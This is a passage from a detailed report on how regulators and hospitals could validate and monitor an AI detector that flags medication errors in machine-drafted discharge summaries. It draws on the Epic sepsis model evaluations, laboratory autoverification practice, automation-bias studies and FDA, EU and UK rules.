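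The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether software is a device before assessing its risk, and not to treat safeguards as decisive. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise small differences in how a maker describes a product could lead to very different requirements. One such difference is whether the product is described as showing a score or as telling a pharmacist to act.

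The Chamber objects to testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, with clear statements of where a system is unreliable. This approach is better for a narrow detector, because a probe that catches wrong doses has no general medical competence to assess.

AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the FDA's existing powers are sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

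Patients also commented on the discussion paper, Reuter reports. Their priorities are clearer from an earlier consultation on AI devices already in use. According to MedTech Dive, patients called for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and companies preferred existing rules. The patients' demand is understandable, because they have little opportunity to notice that a detector missed a wrong dose.

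### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A detector's maker could argue that the product only supports documentation, as Mehri and colleagues do for Epic's drafting tool. Advertising that it reduces medication errors would undermine that argument.

If the detector is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation determines its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Before sale, devices in these classes need a review by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The maker also needs a clinical evaluation, so a good AUROC would not be enough.

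AI devices that need a notified body also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires their makers to manage risks, govern training and test data, keep logs, achieve appropriate accuracy and design for human oversight. The oversight provisions mention automation bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028, and in December it proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. A maker should check which of these changes have become law before planning a launch.

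Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives. Much medical software there falls into Class I, where the maker declares compliance without outside review. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes. NHS England is fairly strict about what counts as a medical device, and its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats generative summarising as likely to make a product one.

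The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator work through difficult questions about AI devices. Taking part does not amount to approval. The standards the MHRA lists in its Airlock workshop report set no minimum sensitivity for an error detector.

### What a maker could supply today

The table applies these rules and proposals to the medication detector. The requests are predictions, because no regulator has published requirements for this kind of product.

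| Likely request | Evidence available today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Document type, patients, user, threshold and model versions | Pharmacists may skip unflagged lines whatever the instructions say |
| Basis for each flag | The medication record beside the flagged line | Nothing comparable for unflagged lines |
| Accuracy of the detector alone | Sensitivity and specificity from consecutive drafts, if the maker pays for labelling | No published probe test on medication lines in discharge summaries |
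| Subgroup results | Reasonable estimates for common patient groups | Too few errors in small groups |
| Independent reference standard | Labels from outside pharmacists | Language models mislabel too many correct lines to replace them |
| Calibration and deferral | A tested threshold and residual error rate | Both can fail at another hospital |
| Test of the final configuration | Results for named versions of the generator and observer | The generator's vendor may change its model |
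| Better performance by users | A study comparing pharmacists with and without flags is feasible | None of the probe studies has done one |
| Quality and risk management | Established ISO and IEC standards | They don't show that the detector works |

The easiest detector to authorise would highlight lines for a pharmacist who still reads all of them. That version saves the least time, so vendors will have a strong incentive to claim that pharmacists can check less. A regulator should ask for much stronger evidence before accepting that claim, because every error the detector misses in a skipped line would reach the patient's other doctors.

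## What should a hospital test for itself?

A hospital should test how well the detector finds errors in its own drafts, with the flags hidden, and then whether its pharmacists catch more errors when they can see the flags. The maker's validation can't answer either question because it comes from other hospitals' records, templates and staff. The clearest warning against relying on it comes from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals got that model as a closed product from their records vendor, and many would get an error detector the same way.

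### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

With the alert threshold set at 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. About 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert was very weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis.

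Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise.

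A detector's maker could, in good faith, count a medication line as wrong only if the physician corrected it before signing. Lines with errors the physician overlooked would then count as correct, and those are the errors the hospital most needs the detector to find.

External tests of the original model at other hospitals produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports.

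In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had already tuned it. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

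| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The vendor's second version performed better than the first at every site, but no single threshold suits all four health systems. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

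The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that window. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at nine Massachusetts-area hospitals and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. A vendor and a hospital could therefore publish quite different figures for the same software without either making an error.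 For medication lines, a hospital similarly has to choose whether to compare the draft with the patient's list at admission, the orders on the last day or the discharge prescriptions.

### What clinical laboratories already do

For years, hospital laboratories have let software decide which results skip human review, a practice called autoverification. *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination* describes it as the automatic release of test results to patients' records, using rules that the laboratory's medical staff have set, documented and tested. The rules check, for example, whether the analyser raised a warning, whether the value is dangerously high or low, and whether it differs too much from the patient's last result. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a system that sends any result that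 breaks a rule to a specialist, along with the name of the rule.

The main guideline, AUTO10-A from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, a US standards body, requires laboratories to test all rules and settings thoroughly before live use, according to *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*. The laboratory in that study first ran its rules on stored results, including abnormal ones that staff picked to see whether the system would hold them back. It then ran the system on live samples but kept the automatic reports out of the hospital's records, while a technologist and a specialist checked every routine case by hand.

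In its *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (2025), Croatia's professional society for laboratory medicine similarly advises laboratories to check every rule, set the acceptance criteria beforehand, and make sure that the system releases no patient results during the check.

This precedent supports testing before release, but laboratory rules are much easier to test than a probe. To test a rule that holds any potassium result above a limit, a technician can enter a higher value and see whether the system holds it. A probe has thousands of weights and no list of rules, so a hospital can only estimate how often it fails.

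A hospital could use a few fixed rules alongside the probe, such as sending every line with insulin, a blood thinner or a child's dose to a pharmacist, regardless of the probe's score. Staff could test these rules the way a laboratory tests its own, and the rules would still work if the probe failed.

Laboratories also separate flagging suspect results from releasing reports. The system in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* has one function that colours suspect results red and another that sends out reports with no red in them. A hospital should start by using its detector only to flag suspect lines, with staff still reading the rest before they go out.

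### A local acceptance process

The process below combines this laboratory practice with the silent sepsis test and advice from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group whose members include health systems and AI companies. No regulator requires this process for error detectors.

**Access and version history.** Before signing, the hospital should confirm that it can save each draft as the generator wrote it, the medication record as it stood at that moment, the detector's score for every line, and the versions of both models. If the archive holds only the physician's edited summary, nobody can count the errors in the draft. The contract should also give the hospital a history of model changes and notice of new ones.

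Hospitals may be unable to get some useful data. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for AI-written discharge summaries does not recommend a calibration check, partly because hospitals have no access to token probabilities. Those probabilities are also the easiest alternative to a probe, so a hospital that can't get them should ask the vendor to compare the two.

The hospital then runs the detector on live drafts with its flags hidden, which is called a silent run or shadow deployment. Dutta and colleagues did this with the sepsis model for more than five months, storing its scores in patients' records but hiding them from clinicians.

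A hospital should test a detector with its flags hidden from staff, before anyone depends on it, because visible flags would bias the results. Wong and colleagues studied the sepsis model after it had gone live, and they warn that its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards a sepsis diagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. They write that a silent comparison of both versions would have been better, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

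Reviewers in a silent run will sometimes find a dangerous error in a summary that has already gone out. They need a quick way to correct it, and they should label drafts within a day or so.

The hospital's own pharmacists label the lines, following the validation design described earlier. They must first agree on which record counts as correct, since the sepsis results show how much the definition can matter.

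**A hospital should test which threshold its staff can handle.** Suppose it sends out 60 summaries a day with ten medication lines each, and 3% of the lines are wrong. That makes 18 errors a day. The table shows three possible thresholds for a hypothetical detector, assuming a pharmacist needs two minutes to resolve each flag.

| Sensitivity | Correct lines flagged | Flags per day | Errors caught per day | Share of flags that are right | Pharmacist time |
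|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 71 | 12.6 | 18% | 2 h 22 min |
| 45% | 3% | 26 | 8.1 | 32% | 51 min |
| 30% | 1% | 11 | 5.4 | 48% | 22 min |

If the pharmacy can spare an hour a day, the middle row shows the best it can do, and the detector will leave about ten wrong lines unflagged every day. The hour may still be well spent, since checking 26 random lines in the same time would turn up fewer than one error. But managers should know about the ten missed errors before they buy, because a vendor would naturally quote the sensitivity from the top row.

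After the silent evaluation, flags go live on one ward, where pharmacists still read every line. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) also places a small pilot at this stage. The hospital should record how long staff spend on each flag, how often they dismiss correct flags, and how many errors they find in unflagged lines. If it shows flags on a random half of the drafts, it can also compare pharmacists' work with and without them.

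The hospital should write down in advance what would make it switch the detector off, and who can do so without asking the vendor. CHAI also advises setting clear criteria for retiring a tool. Triggers could include an unannounced change of generator, or evidence that pharmacists catch fewer errors with the flags than without them.

A third trigger could come from counting misses. If about 1% of unflagged lines appeared to be wrong in the silent run, a check of 200 such lines should find about two errors. If the rate were still 1%, six or more would turn up less than 2% of the time, so that is a reasonable point to pause. This rule is slow to detect moderate harm, though. If the true rate had tripled to 3%, one check of 200 lines would trigger a pause only a little more than half the time.

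### Do people catch more errors with the software?

Radiologists have used software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for decades, with mixed results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the marks. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whose cancer had been missed at screening. With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of cancer-free women they would have recalled for more tests also rose, from 17% to 24%. That is two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, in a set where a quarter of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, each extra cancer found would come with far more false recalls.

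The software failed to mark 15 of the 31 cancers, and the average could hide a drop in sensitivity on those. For example, if sensitivity had risen from 32% to 60% on the marked cancers and fallen to 23% on the unmarked ones, overall sensitivity would still be 42%. A hospital testing a detector should therefore report pharmacists' results separately for errors the detector flagged and errors it missed.

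Results from everyday practice are less favourable than those from that experiment. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities, with more than 300,000 patients. The study found no benefit from the software and significantly lower sensitivity when radiologists used it. Because the study was retrospective, differences between patients or readers may explain part of the result, but sensitivity would be expected to fall if radiologists looked less carefully at unmarked areas. However, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a scoping review, cites a systematic review in which most studies found higher sensitivity when a single reader used the software, along with more recalls.

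Wrong advice can do more damage than missing advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The experiment was a severe test, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. It still suggests that a hospital can't rely on its readers' experience to protect it from wrong advice.

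Researchers have begun to find this kind of automation bias with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on written breast imaging cases. Residents at the higher of two training levels had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, though the size of that effect is uncertain with so few residents. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a sign of overreliance among physicians who received AI suggestions.

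All of these were simulations or written cases, and the main trial in real clinics found no such effect. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, but weaker evidence about error detectors, because similar notes don't show whether a physician would notice a mistake the software had missed.

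None of these studies tested pharmacists with a medication detector, so a hospital has to measure for itself whether the detector makes its pharmacists less careful. One practical way is to plant errors in copies of old drafts and have pharmacists check them. Half the pharmacists see the detector's output, which leaves some of the errors unflagged, and the other half see plain drafts. If the first group catches fewer of the unflagged errors, the detector is making them less careful. Using planted errors distorts this comparison less than it would distort a test of the detector, because both groups look for the same errors.

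### False reassurance and alert fatigue

Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as changing a correct dose because the detector flagged it. An omission error, which is the larger danger with a detector, is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a pharmacist skips unflagged lines.

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem. When most flags are false, staff start to dismiss them without looking, including the correct ones. The second version of the sepsis model would give staff between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

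The two problems can add up. Take the pharmacist from the previous section, who catches 80 of 100 errors alone and uses a detector that flags 70. If fatigue leads them to dismiss one correct flag in ten, they must find 17 of the 30 unflagged errors to match their unaided work, instead of ten. A pharmacist who has begun to trust unflagged lines might well find fewer than 17.

Changing the threshold eases one problem but worsens the other, since fewer flags mean more missed errors. Making each flag easy to check may help with both. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. This is another reason to show the matching record entry beside a flag instead of a paragraph on why the model flagged the line. The screen could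 also show the matching entry beside each unflagged line, so that reading the whole list takes little extra effort.

### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

The most prominent US guidance on local testing is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by CHAI and the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It tells hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital. It also recommends agreeing during contracting on who will monitor the tool.

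The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy. It recommends that hospitals check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with documentation. A hospital should put a medication error detector in the stricter group, even though it could be classed as a documentation tool, because a wrong dose in a discharge summary can reach the patient.

CHAI's risk categories are similarly hard to apply to a detector whose users skip unflagged lines. A tool is low risk on human oversight if an expert always reviews its output before anyone acts, and high risk if no expert does. The detector's flags would be low risk and the unflagged lines high, and the hospital should rate it by the unflagged lines. CHAI's framework for discharge summaries is less helpful, since it recommends ways to score a summary's quality but lists no methods for use after deployment.

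In May 2026, CHAI (2026) published playbooks that turn the guidance into policies, worksheets and checklists. The Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary AI certification on 1 June. Health care organisations can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Reviewers looked at its governance, privacy safeguards, risk and bias processes, monitoring, transparency and staff training.

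The Joint Commission's certificate covers the organisation, not its products. It is good evidence that a hospital has someone responsible for AI and a process for catching problems, which many lack. According to CHAI, 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI tools, but fewer than 30% have a formal governance framework. Like an ISO certificate, the Joint Commission's certificate is not evidence of how well a detector works, and vendors shouldn't cite their customers' certificates as such.

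### Hospitals too small to run the tests

A small hospital may have one pharmacist, no data team and little power to negotiate with Epic. CHAI lists similar limits for community health centres, along with staff turnover that makes training hard to sustain.

Small hospitals also see few errors. Two of the nine hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues were critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had between 19 and 102 sepsis cases over five and a half months, depending on how sepsis was defined. For a medication detector, the main obstacle would be labour. A hospital with five discharges a day, ten medication lines in each and a 3% error rate would need more than five months to collect the 246 errors needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity. If two reviewers each spent a minute on every line, they would need about 270 hours in total.

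Hospitals can share the work of testing, and CHAI suggests that health centres explore shared services with their peers. Ten small hospitals that use the same generator, template and detector version could pool their drafts and have one team of pharmacists label them. The pooled result would still be an average, and the sepsis thresholds show how far hospitals can differ. Each hospital should therefore compare its own flag rate with the group's, which takes no labelling. If the detector flags 4% of lines across the group but 12% at one hospital, that hospital's drafts differ in some way from the group's, and the pooled sensitivity may not apply there.

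Each hospital can also run a small check. A pharmacist reads 300 random unflagged lines, which takes about five hours. If the pharmacist finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged lines are wrong. This doesn't measure sensitivity, but at a hospital where errors are common, it would reveal a detector that has stopped working.

A hospital that can't do even this much testing could still use a detector to highlight lines, but only if a pharmacist reads the whole list.

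## How should a detector be monitored after release?

A hospital should keep checking a random sample of unflagged lines for as long as it uses a detector, because little else will reveal the errors the detector misses. The US reporting system for medical devices relies on someone noticing a failure and linking it to the product, which rarely happens with a wrong line of text. The FDA is now asking whether stronger monitoring could make up for weaker evidence before release.

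### What the US system records

If the detector is a medical device, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that the product may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

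These reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined MAUDE reports for about 950 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. It concludes that the system is not good enough to assess whether such devices are safe and effective.

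In a recall, a company corrects a product or removes it from use, usually voluntarily. For software, the correction is often a patch. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a good reason to monitor a new detector most closely in its first months. The other 890 devices may still have been unsafe, because a company can only recall a product for a fault it knows about.

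### Why a missed text error rarely produces a report

Suppose a hospital sends out 600 medication lines a day and its detector performs as described on the earlier sample label, with 1.1% of unflagged lines wrong. About six wrong lines a day would go unflagged, or more than 2,000 a year, and very few of them would lead to a report.

Someone first has to notice the error. A family doctor who reads "aspirin 325 mg" in a discharge summary may have no reason to doubt it. A doctor who does notice is likely to blame the physician who signed the summary, or perhaps the generator, and may not know that a detector exists.

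Even if a hospital traces the error to the detector, it may not be required to report anything. Under FDA rules, a malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the label states that the detector misses about a third of errors, missing one more dosing error is arguably normal performance. A fall in sensitivity from 68% to 40% would be a malfunction, but a hospital could not identify it from a single patient's case.

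Reading a sample of outputs finds errors that no one has reported. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, described a panel's review of 3,000 radiology reports. According to the meeting minutes, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative-AI Enabled Devices* (FDA, 2024), 4.8% of the AI-written impressions had a clinically significant error. After radiologists edited them, the rate was 1%, though the minutes also give it as 0.5%.

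Comparing the draft with the signed version takes less work than a panel review, and hospitals could automate it. But Peter Elkin, a committee member, warned that one clinician's correction may be wrong.

### EU and UK duties

EU law puts more weight on looking for problems before anyone complains. The Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a plan for actively collecting data on its product's performance. Makers of Class IIa devices must update a safety report at least every two years, and makers of Class IIb and III devices at least every year. All manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies or the threat to public health is serious.

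The EU's trend reporting rule is the most useful one for a detector. It requires a manufacturer to tell regulators about a significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefits and risks. A growing number of missed dose errors could therefore require a report before any patient suffers serious harm. But the manufacturer can't count the misses without checked samples from hospitals.

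Great Britain adopted similar rules in June 2025, which require monitoring plans, periodic reports and trend reporting. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. None of these laws requires a manufacturer to audit unflagged outputs, though a notified body could reasonably ask why a detector's monitoring plan omits such audits.

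### Change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists changes a manufacturer expects to make and the tests each one must pass. The FDA reviews the plan as part of a marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. According to Covington, the first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to start on the plan while they design the product.

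In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The table uses illustrative entries to show how a plan could handle a new generator when the probe reads a separate observer model.

| Part of the plan | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Refit the probe's weights and reset its threshold after a generator update; keep the same intended use, error types, patient group and observer |
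| Protocol: data | Label new drafts from at least two hospitals; use different patients for training, threshold setting and testing |
| Protocol: test | Include at least 246 errors; show with 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeds 60%; flag no more than 12% of correct lines |
| Protocol: release | Tell hospitals in advance and give them a new label |
| Risk assessment | Refitting could lower sensitivity to older error types, so rerun the previous test set as well |

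The manufacturer should first test the old probe on the new drafts and refit it only if it fails that test. A probe that still catches 68.5% of errors would meet the sensitivity requirement nearly nine times in ten, while one that catches 60% would meet it about one time in 20.

At a 3% error rate, finding 246 errors requires reading about 8,200 lines. A hospital that generates 600 lines a day would need about two weeks to produce that many, and its pharmacists would have to read every line in the meantime. The manufacturer could avoid most of that delay by running the new generator on past patients' records before the switch.

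Some changes don't belong in such a plan. Taking activations from a different model calls for a new detector and a new application. Telling pharmacists they can skip unflagged lines would change the intended use, so it should also need a new application.

### Monitoring in the FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring generative AI devices, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and payers, according to MedTech Dive. Wilson Sonsini describes three methods the agency is considering.

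The first is periodic re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer repeats its tests on a schedule and after events such as a model update, then compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. Rerunning the same labelled drafts would quickly reveal a change in the detector's software, but not a change in the hospital's patients or in the generator's mistakes.

Independent clinicians could also review samples of real inputs and outputs. This is the only one of the three methods that directly finds new kinds of error, but it takes the most labour. The paper's third method, drift monitoring, checks for changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model. A hospital could track the length of its drafts, the mix of drugs and the share of lines the detector flags. These measurements don't use labels, so they can show that something has changed but not whether the detector has become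 less accurate.

The FDA has not decided how much control it needs over updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options run from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) fall between the two.

Updates by the developer of the underlying model are harder to control, because the device's manufacturer may not know about them. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to them, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In October 2024, Innolitics proposed one such technical control, rerunning a performance test every night in case a cloud vendor had changed the model. For the discharge example, the manufacturer could send the same stored patient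 records to the generator each night. Because the wording will vary between runs, the test should compare error rates and flag rates, not exact text.

### Can software do the monitoring?

A detector already scores every line, so it could serve as the kind of supervisory software the FDA asks about. However, its flag rate is a poor measure of how often the generator is wrong.

The sample label's detector catches 68.5% of errors and flags 10% of correct lines. At a 3% error rate, it flags 11.8% of all lines. If the generator's error rate doubled to 6%, the flag rate would rise only to 13.5%, because most flags are false alarms. The flag rate would also reach 13.5% if the generator's error rate stayed at 3% and the detector began flagging 11.8% of correct lines instead of 10%. Someone has to check a sample of lines to know which change happened.

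ARPA-H, a US agency that funds high-risk health research, has two programmes on monitoring clinical AI. PRECISE-AI, launched in 2024, aims to build tools that detect when a clinical AI product is getting worse, find the cause and correct it. ADVOCATE, announced in early 2026, aims to develop AI agents that help manage heart disease and a separate supervisory agent to monitor them. Both are research programmes, so neither shows that a hospital can already leave monitoring to software. ADVOCATE is closer to the FDA's question, since its supervisory agent would also need evidence of how many failures it catches.

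### Should better monitoring allow weaker evidence before release?

The discussion paper asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should. A study before release tests one version on one population, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company with no revenue yet. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and it continues for as long as the product is in use. Innolitics is a consultancy to device companies and would benefit from the change, but the evidence on distribution shift shows that it is right about the limits of testing at a single point in time.

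The FDA has tried something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect real-world data on digital health products without first meeting the usual authorisation requirements, MedTech Dive reports. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

Lenz is more doubtful. FDA guidance allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She adds that the proposed monitoring may require new legal authority. Current quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a product again after a design change, but a generative device can drift without one.

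Another objection is that the monitoring may not happen. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham told the FDA committee that many AI devices already on the market lack enough real-world oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". If the FDA accepts less evidence before release and the monitoring then fails, patients lose both protections.

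Responses to an earlier FDA request suggest that this danger is real. On 30 September 2025, the agency asked how to measure AI devices' performance in practice, including what data to use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive describes sharp disagreement about who should do the work.

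The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to require manufacturers to monitor their tools, since many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to do it. It also wanted adverse event reports to cover risks specific to AI. But it asked the agency to focus on tools for diagnosis and treatment rather than those for decision support or administration. A medication detector could easily be placed in the second group, even though its misses can affect treatment.

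An error detector needs monitoring after release even if it is locked, meaning that it doesn't change on its own. A probe's weights can stay fixed while the generator, the template and the patients all change. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, however, suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after release, and AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements".

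Patients asked for information that the other groups mostly overlooked. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic condition, wanted notice when a model changes. The Light Collective, a patient group, wanted the FDA to count extra visits, extra tests and confusion about a care plan. A wrong line about medication could cause any of these without leading to an injury report.

For a medication detector, it makes sense to leave some questions to monitoring after release, but not basic accuracy. Two pharmacists can label the 20,100 lines behind the sample label in about 670 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a medical product, so a manufacturer has no good reason to learn its detector's sensitivity from live patients instead. Accuracy in small groups is harder to measure before release. The sample label has only 12 errors from dialysis patients, and a study large enough to measure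 that group precisely could delay a useful product for years. A regulator could allow release on the condition that pharmacists still read every dialysis patient's list, and let the manufacturer remove that condition once monitoring has collected enough errors to measure the detector's accuracy in that group.

The FDA could make such a condition binding. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, told the committee that the agency had required a post-release performance plan as a special control for a sepsis device. The agency could create similar controls for new types of generative devices through the De Novo route.

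### A monitoring plan for the discharge detector

The manufacturer and the hospital should share the monitoring. The manufacturer can rerun tests and compare hospitals, while the hospital has the patients' records and the pharmacists. This plan assumes 600 lines a day and the performance stated on the sample label.

| Check | Frequency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun stored, labelled drafts | Every night and after each update | Suspend if scores change without a recorded update, or if sensitivity falls below the agreed minimum |
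| Share of lines flagged | Weekly | Investigate if it leaves the range 10.3–13.3% |
| 200 random unflagged lines | Weekly | Suspend if the sequential test described below raises an alarm |
| 20 whole summaries, for missing drugs | Weekly | Alert the generator's vendor if omissions increase |
| Generator updates | Whenever the vendor announces one | Read every line until the detector passes a retest |

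During a suspension, pharmacists go back to reading every line, and the screen stops showing which lines have no flag. The hospital can keep running the detector in the background to find out what went wrong. If a missed error seriously harms a patient, the hospital should investigate at once, without waiting for any weekly figure.

The weekly range for the flag rate allows for chance variation. With about 4,200 lines a week, three standard deviations come to about 1.5 percentage points if lines are independent. But errors and false alarms tend to cluster in the same summaries, so the hospital should widen the range if the flag rate varied more than this during its silent run.

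The hospital can estimate the base rate by adding the errors confirmed in flagged lines to an estimate of those in unflagged lines. In a typical week, pharmacists might confirm 86 errors among 494 flagged lines. If the audit finds two errors in a sample of 200 unflagged lines, that implies about 37 errors among all 3,706 unflagged lines. The total is 123 errors in 4,200 lines, or 2.9%. A single week's audit is too small for a reliable estimate, since finding four errors instead of two would raise the estimated base rate to 3.8%. The hospital should therefore average over a month or more.

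The audit takes a pharmacist about three hours and 20 minutes a week, at one minute per line. Small hospitals could pool their audits, as they could pool their initial tests.

### A test that staff can check at any time

If the hospital audits the detector weekly, using a separate test each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Testing once a year would keep that chance at 5% but could leave a broken detector in use for months.

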